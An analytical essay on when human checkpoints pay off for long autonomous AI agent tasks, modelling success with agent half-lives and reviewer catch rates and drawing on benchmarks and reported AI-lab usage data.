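There is only weak evidence so far that AI critics help people find serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but the reviews did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. The reviews had drawn their attention to the issues the AI had flagged.

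Critics may also miss the same errors as the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short programs, each with one planted bug. Some of the bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as always dividing an insurance premium by 365 days when the rule called for the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the rule. Using models from different developers didn't remove the problem. Each experiment used only five programs, so the percentages mean little, but the explanation is convincing: a critic can't tell that prices are in cents if nothing it reads gives the unit.

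The remedy is to give the critic information that the agent didn't use. According to Wang and colleagues' annotating model, an independent AI judge that read the neglected evidence could have found the fault in 74% of the failed runs, more than any other control they considered. For the billing job, the critic would get the database documentation and some real invoices, but not the agent's summary.

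Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. Halfway through the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They recognised defects more reliably, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of the gain, and participants may have started to expect traps. A company could give its reviewers similar feedback by planting a few known errors in copies of its agent's work, which would also let it estimate their catch rate.

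## Whether checkpoints pay most on the long tasks where autonomy is prized

A company saves the most time by leaving an agent alone on long jobs, but those are also the jobs where the agent is most likely to fail. To weigh the time saved against the risk of failure, suppose a job of length T is worth vT if it is done correctly and nothing if it is faulty. In the examples, v is $100 per hour, which is what a professional would charge.

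### What review adds at each length

If nobody reviews the work, its expected value is

$$vT\,e^{-\lambda T}$$

The average value of an attempt is highest when the task length T is 1/λ, or 1.44 half-lives. For the weaker billing agent, which has a half-life of four hours, the peak comes at 5.8 hours, where an attempt is worth $212 on average. An attempt at the 16-hour job is worth $100 on average, not much more than the $84 for a one-hour job. The peak comes later if value grows faster than length. If value grew with the square of length, the peak would come at 2.89 half-lives, but the average would still fall beyond that point because the chance of success declines exponentially.

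A perfect reviewer with unlimited retries raises the success rate to 100%. At the earlier prices of $5 for an hour's worth of agent work and $50 for a review, each hour of progress costs $35 if the work is checked every four hours. The company keeps the other $65 of each hour's value however long the job is, so the total value of reviewed work keeps rising with T.

There are three ways to measure how much the checkpoints add. The success rate with review is $2^{T/H}$ times the rate without it, and this ratio grows without limit. The total gain, before costs, is

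$$vT\left(1-e^{-\lambda T}\right)$$

which also keeps growing. But the number of reviews is proportional to T for a fixed interval, so the gain per review is proportional to $1-e^{-\lambda T}$, which can never exceed 1. The table shows all three for the weaker agent with hourly checks.

| Job length | Half-lives | Ratio of success rates | Total gain | Gain per review | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
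| 1 hour | 1/4 | 1.2 | $16 | $13 | 16% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 2 | $200 | $42 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 16 | $1,500 | $79 | 94% |
| 64 hours | 16 | 65,536 | $6,400 | $84 | almost 100% |

A company with plenty of reviewers should care about the total gain, which is largest on the longest jobs. If reviewers are scarce, it should care about the gain per review instead, so it should not assign them to one-hour jobs but has little reason to prefer a 64-hour job to a 16-hour one. At $50 a review, hourly checks on this agent pay for themselves only on jobs longer than about five hours.

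These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. Imperfect review only lengthens the half-life, so the value of reviewed work also peaks and then falls. The next table gives the total gain for short review intervals, assuming that nobody later finds an error that the first review missed.

| Job length | Perfect reviewer | 80% catch rate | 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $200 | $148 | $83 |
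| 16 hours | $1,500 | $819 | $300 |
| 32 hours | $3,188 | $1,043 | $188 |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $696 | $25 |

With an 80% catch rate, the gain from checkpoints is largest on jobs of about 30 hours. With a 50% catch rate, close to what most of the studies of reviewers found, it is largest at about 17 hours. Much longer jobs fail with or without review. The gain therefore grows with task length only up to a point that depends on how good the reviewers are.

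### Length relative to the half-life

These formulas depend on the number of half-lives in a job, not its length in hours, and half-lives have been growing quickly. The table shows results for the 16-hour job as the half-life rises from four hours to 32. The dates are extrapolated backwards and forwards from the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, using their doubling time of 3.6 months.

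| Half-life | Leading public model, on trend | Success without review | Most that review can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | January 2026 | 6% | $1,500 |
| 8 hours | May 2026 | 25% | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | August 2026 | 50% | $800 |
| 32 hours | December 2026 | 71% | $469 |

The whole change takes about 11 months, but the dates are rough. If the horizons are off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, every date moves by about four months. The same reanalysis found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would move the dates one to two months earlier. It could not rule out that METR had used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

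If this trend continues, a company that keeps giving its agents 16-hour jobs will need checkpoints less and less. But if it moves on to 128-hour jobs when the half-life reaches 32 hours, its jobs will again last four half-lives, and the success rate will be back at 6%, with eight times as much value at stake.

Agents may be much further behind on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's trend and the tasks agents complete inside AI companies is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, which implies a half-life of about 50 minutes under a constant hazard. Yet Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without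 help, which implies a half-life of about 2.7 hours if those tasks typically take three hours.

Both figures rest on OpenAI's data, and no single constant hazard fits them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would fit, and Udinmwen's other numbers suggest such a mixture. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). With either half-life, a 16-hour job at OpenAI is at least six half-lives long, compared with about 0.6 half-lives on METR's chart. To decide whether a job is long enough for checkpoints, a company needs its agent's record on that kind of work.

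### Automated checks in place of people

Much of the gain from checkpoints may not require a person. A test suite can find an error and send the agent back as well as a reviewer can, at almost no cost. If automatic checks catch a fraction g of fatal errors, a perfect human reviewer can add at most

$$vT\left(1-e^{-(1-g)\lambda T}\right)$$

When g is 80%, human review can add at most $681 to the weaker agent's 16-hour job, compared with $1,500 without the tests. The gain still grows with the job's length, but with the tests, a job has to be five times as long for human review to raise its success rate by the same amount.

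The best evidence for this objection comes from *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, about as long as the billing job. *LongCLI-Bench* tested agents alone and with several kinds of help. In one setup, the agent saw the test results after each round and tried again. In another, a person gave it a plan in advance, without any code. In a third, the agent could ask a person for guidance up to three times, and the person explained the next steps without writing code.

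| Help given | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| None, at least one success in three attempts | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Test results between attempts | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| A person's plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Guidance on request | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Test results alone produced 71% of the improvement that Codex got from a plan and guidance together, and 85% of Claude Code's. With 20 tasks, each task counts for five percentage points, so the gap between test results and a person's plan is too small to mean much. Simple retries helped far less. If Claude Code's attempts had been independent and its tasks equally hard, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded 42% of the time. The actual rate was 25%, which is more evidence that an agent needs to learn what went wrong.

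However, the experiment favored automatic checks, because Feng and colleagues wrote tests for every requirement. Each task took about 40 hours on average to construct. A company that needs a new billing system rarely has a complete test suite for it, and writing one could cost more than reviewing the work. Repeated correction could also break existing features. Claude Code left them intact in 95% of tasks after the second round but 90% after the third, probably because it was changing more of the program each time.

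Tests also have to specify what a good result is, which is difficult for some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's November 2026 update. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article's explanation is that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

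These results suggest that human review will keep its value longest in judging whether an evaluation measures something useful. An evaluation can run without errors and pass every test of its code while measuring something nobody needs to know. A second model acting as a critic may not notice, since a critic's task is close to assessing an argument, which models did worse than people. The findings are less informative about checkpoints, because METR's staff judged whole evaluations and nobody tested whether they could have spotted a useless one when the model had only half designed it.

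An agent's own checks could also include knowing when to ask for help, though current agents may not be good at this. *Kolab* (2026) collected more than 115 hours of recordings of 50 professionals working with agents, and tested whether models could predict how the professionals would use an agent's contributions. The models overestimated the collaboration and struggled to distinguish good collaborations from bad ones. An agent with that weakness might carry on when its user would have wanted to step in.

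### Busy reviewers and slow answers

A company may want autonomy because nobody is free to review the agents' work, and then knowing that a review would be valuable helps little. In some places, agents already produce work faster than people can read it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Reviewing all that output carefully would leave its researchers little time for anything else.

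The cost of a review should also include the cost of waiting for it. Suppose each checkpoint holds up the billing job for 12 hours because the reviewer has gone home, and each hour of delay costs the company $20. A $50 review then costs $290. At that price, even with the best interval between checkpoints, an hour of progress with the weaker agent costs about $150, so paying the professional $100 an hour would be cheaper.

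The company could instead let the agent continue while it waits for the reviewer. If the agent does another four hours' worth of work before the reviewer arrives, and there is a 50% chance that the previous stretch contains a fatal error, the expected waste is $10, much less than the $240 cost of delay. Making the agent wait makes sense when its work is expensive or its next actions would be hard to reverse, but a cheap agent working on files can usually keep going.

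Delay also matters less when the alternative is a person doing the job. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Claude Code's unaided attempts averaged 17.6 minutes on tasks that take an expert about 17 hours. At that speed, the weaker agent would do the 32 hours of work it needs with four-hour checks in about 34 minutes, and eight half-hour reviews would add four hours. The job would take less than five hours, compared with two working days for a person. The benchmark may make agents look faster than they are because many gave up early, and the estimate assumes a reviewer is available at once. But reviews would take up most of the time, so a company in a hurry should look for ways to shorten them.

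People don't always want autonomy on long tasks. *Kolab* assumes that people working with agents on such tasks care more about continuing interaction, such as revising the plan, than about whether the agent can finish in one attempt. If so, some of the work that a checkpoint seems to add is work the user wanted to do anyway.

### Tasks that suit checkpoints badly

Some long tasks depend on one hard decision. Suppose an agent on a 16-hour job has a 30% chance of choosing the right design for the billing database in the first hour, and a half-life of 64 hours for everything else. It completes the job 25% of the time. A perfect review right after the design decision, with any needed correction, raises that to 84%. Three more reviews could add only 16 points between them, or about five each. The first checkpoint would be just as valuable on a shorter job with the same decision, so its value has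 little to do with the job's length.

*LongCLI-Bench* offers some support for this picture. Giving Claude Code a plan raised its success rate from 17% to 58%, and adding guidance during the work raised it only three more points. In about two-fifths of its unaided attempts, it completed less than 30% of the task's steps. But a good plan lowers the risk in every later step, so the result doesn't prove that each task had a single obstacle. Codex also gained another eight points from guidance after it had a plan.

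Other work is hard to judge before it is finished. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) argues that a person asked to approve an agent's next step often can't see what it will lead to. Its example is a flight with a tight connection, which looks fine on the booking page but limits everything after it. The agent can explore many continuations, but the reviewer sees only the one it proposes. The paper recommends simulating each option's consequences and showing them to the reviewer before they decide.

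This would help with a travel plan, where a program can calculate what happens if the first flight is late. It would help much less with choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. When errors become visible only at the end, earlier checkpoints catch nothing, even if a long job is very likely to fail, and the company has to rely on a final review and repeated attempts at the whole job.

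Task length also matters less when an action is irreversible, because a review beforehand can prevent harm that a reset could not undo. If sending wrong invoices to every customer would cost $10,000, a $50 review just before the billing agent sends them is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%, assuming the reviewer would catch it. The weaker agent reaches that risk in less than two minutes' worth of work, so the review is worth doing even on a very short job.

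### Comparison with a person working alone

The comparison so far has been with an unreviewed agent, but on long jobs the real alternative is often a person doing the work. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, compares an agent with a person using a simple calculation based on Ord's model. It assumes that the agent has a half-life of five hours, takes 80 steps for each hour of human time, and repeats the entire task until it succeeds. Each step costs $0.22, with a surcharge for longer tasks, and the person costs $150 an hour.

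| Task length | Average attempts | Cost with the agent | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | 27.9 | $15,574 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 256 | about $243,000 | $6,000 |

The agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 14 hours, but beyond that its cost rises steeply. The actual break-even point is probably somewhat lower, because the table seems to include the cost of human oversight only once per job. If oversight cost the same $90 for each of the 9.2 attempts at a 16-hour task, the total would be about $4,060.

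Stakenborg rightly concludes that the half-life matters far more than the price of agent work, but overstates the difference. The essay puts the break-even length at 40 to 60 hours once the half-life doubles from five hours to ten, but by its own formula the break-even length only doubles, to about 27 hours. Each halving of the price of agent work adds one half-life to the break-even length, so with a five-hour half-life, a 25-fold price cut would add about 23 hours. That is a large improvement, though smaller than the effect of half-lives that grow tenfold in a year.

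The essay also estimates that splitting the 24-hour task into four to eight pieces would bring the cost down to between one and two times that of a person. Its own prices suggest a lower figure. Six four-hour pieces would cost about $1,820, half of what the person costs, if each attempt requires $77 of agent work and a $90 review, each piece takes 1.74 attempts on average, and each handover to the next piece costs $15. Stakenborg's more cautious estimate may still be closer to the truth, because agents lose context between pieces and some work, such as designing a system's architecture, doesn't divide cleanly.

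With perfect checkpoints, whether an agent is cheaper than a person depends on the agent's half-life and not on the length of the job, since both costs grow in proportion to length. At the billing company's prices, with the best interval between $50 reviews, an agent needs a half-life of at least 65 minutes to be cheaper than the professional. The weaker agent's half-life is well above that. An agent with the 50-minute half-life implied by Naam's figure for OpenAI would cost more than the professional at any job length.

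The calculation leaves out the option of repairing a failed attempt, which could be cheaper than checkpoints. Stakenborg points out that failed attempts often contain useful work, and that a person can finish a 70%-complete job faster than they could do it from scratch. Suppose the weaker agent makes one attempt at the 16-hour job, a perfect reviewer checks the result, and the professional repairs it if necessary. If repairs take four hours, the job costs $505 on average, compared with $560 for a review every four hours. Checkpoints are cheaper only if repairs take more than about 4.6 hours. Repairs will probably take longer when the agent has been building on an error for longer, which also favours checkpoints on long jobs. Nobody seems to have measured repair times for agents' failed work.

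Both calculations also assume that the person always succeeds and that agent work is cheap, but agent work isn't cheap for everyone. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. A reviewer paid $100 an hour costs $800 for an eight-hour day. For the heaviest users, a checkpoint could pay for itself just through the agent work it saves.

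### Evidence on task length

No published study appears to measure whether the gain from human intervention rises with task length. The closest evidence is OpenAI's record of its own researchers' work, in which an AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person, whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

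This shows how often people step in, but not how much they help. People more than doubled the number of successes if all of those tasks would have failed without the intervention, but added nothing if all of them would have succeeded anyway. A longer task also gives people more opportunities to intervene, so the frequency would rise with length even if interventions were useless. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and human judgment may matter most on those.

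Experiments can measure the gain from human involvement, but those available so far don't compare it across task lengths. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), the older model GPT-4.1 passed 39% of coding tasks working alone, 52% with a moderate level of human involvement and 64% with a higher level. Across coding and research tasks, when involvement rose from the moderate to the higher level, the agent solved 27 tasks it had previously failed but failed 13 it had previously solved. On the research tasks alone, it gained eight and lost seven, so the extra involvement made almost no net difference.

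*RealCLI* (2026) compared agents that received complete instructions at the start with agents that worked interactively, and found no overall gain from interaction. In the interactive mode, 17.9% of trials changed from failures to passes and 18.5% from passes to failures, so the pass rate fell by 0.6 percentage points. Some of those changes would have happened between any two runs of the same task. The interactive runs were also longer for every model and category of task, with the typical number of tool calls rising by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6 depending on the model. But this kind of interaction differs from a reviewer finding an error and resetting the work, so the result is weaker evidence against checkpoints than against the assumption that any human contact helps.

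Human help added 35 to 45 points on the very long tasks in *LongCLI-Bench*, but we can learn little about the effect of task length by comparing that gain with the gains in these studies, because the models, tasks and forms of help differed. Feng and colleagues also selected tasks that agents found difficult, which left more room for improvement than other tasks of the same length would.

A proper test would need the same agents and reviewers on tasks of several lengths. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a partial model. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Because everyone worked with an AI model on a single task, the pilot can't show what the people added or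 how their contribution changes with task length. But a test of checkpoints could use the same method, randomly choosing which agents get a reviewer.

For such an experiment, the constant-hazard model predicts that perfect review would raise the success rate by up to 16 percentage points on tasks a quarter as long as the half-life, 50 points at one half-life and 94 points at four. With a catch rate of 50%, the gains would be about 8, 21 and 19 points, so the gain would stop growing before four half-lives. A company that runs many agents could test this on its own jobs by skipping checkpoints at random, except those just before an action that it can't undo.
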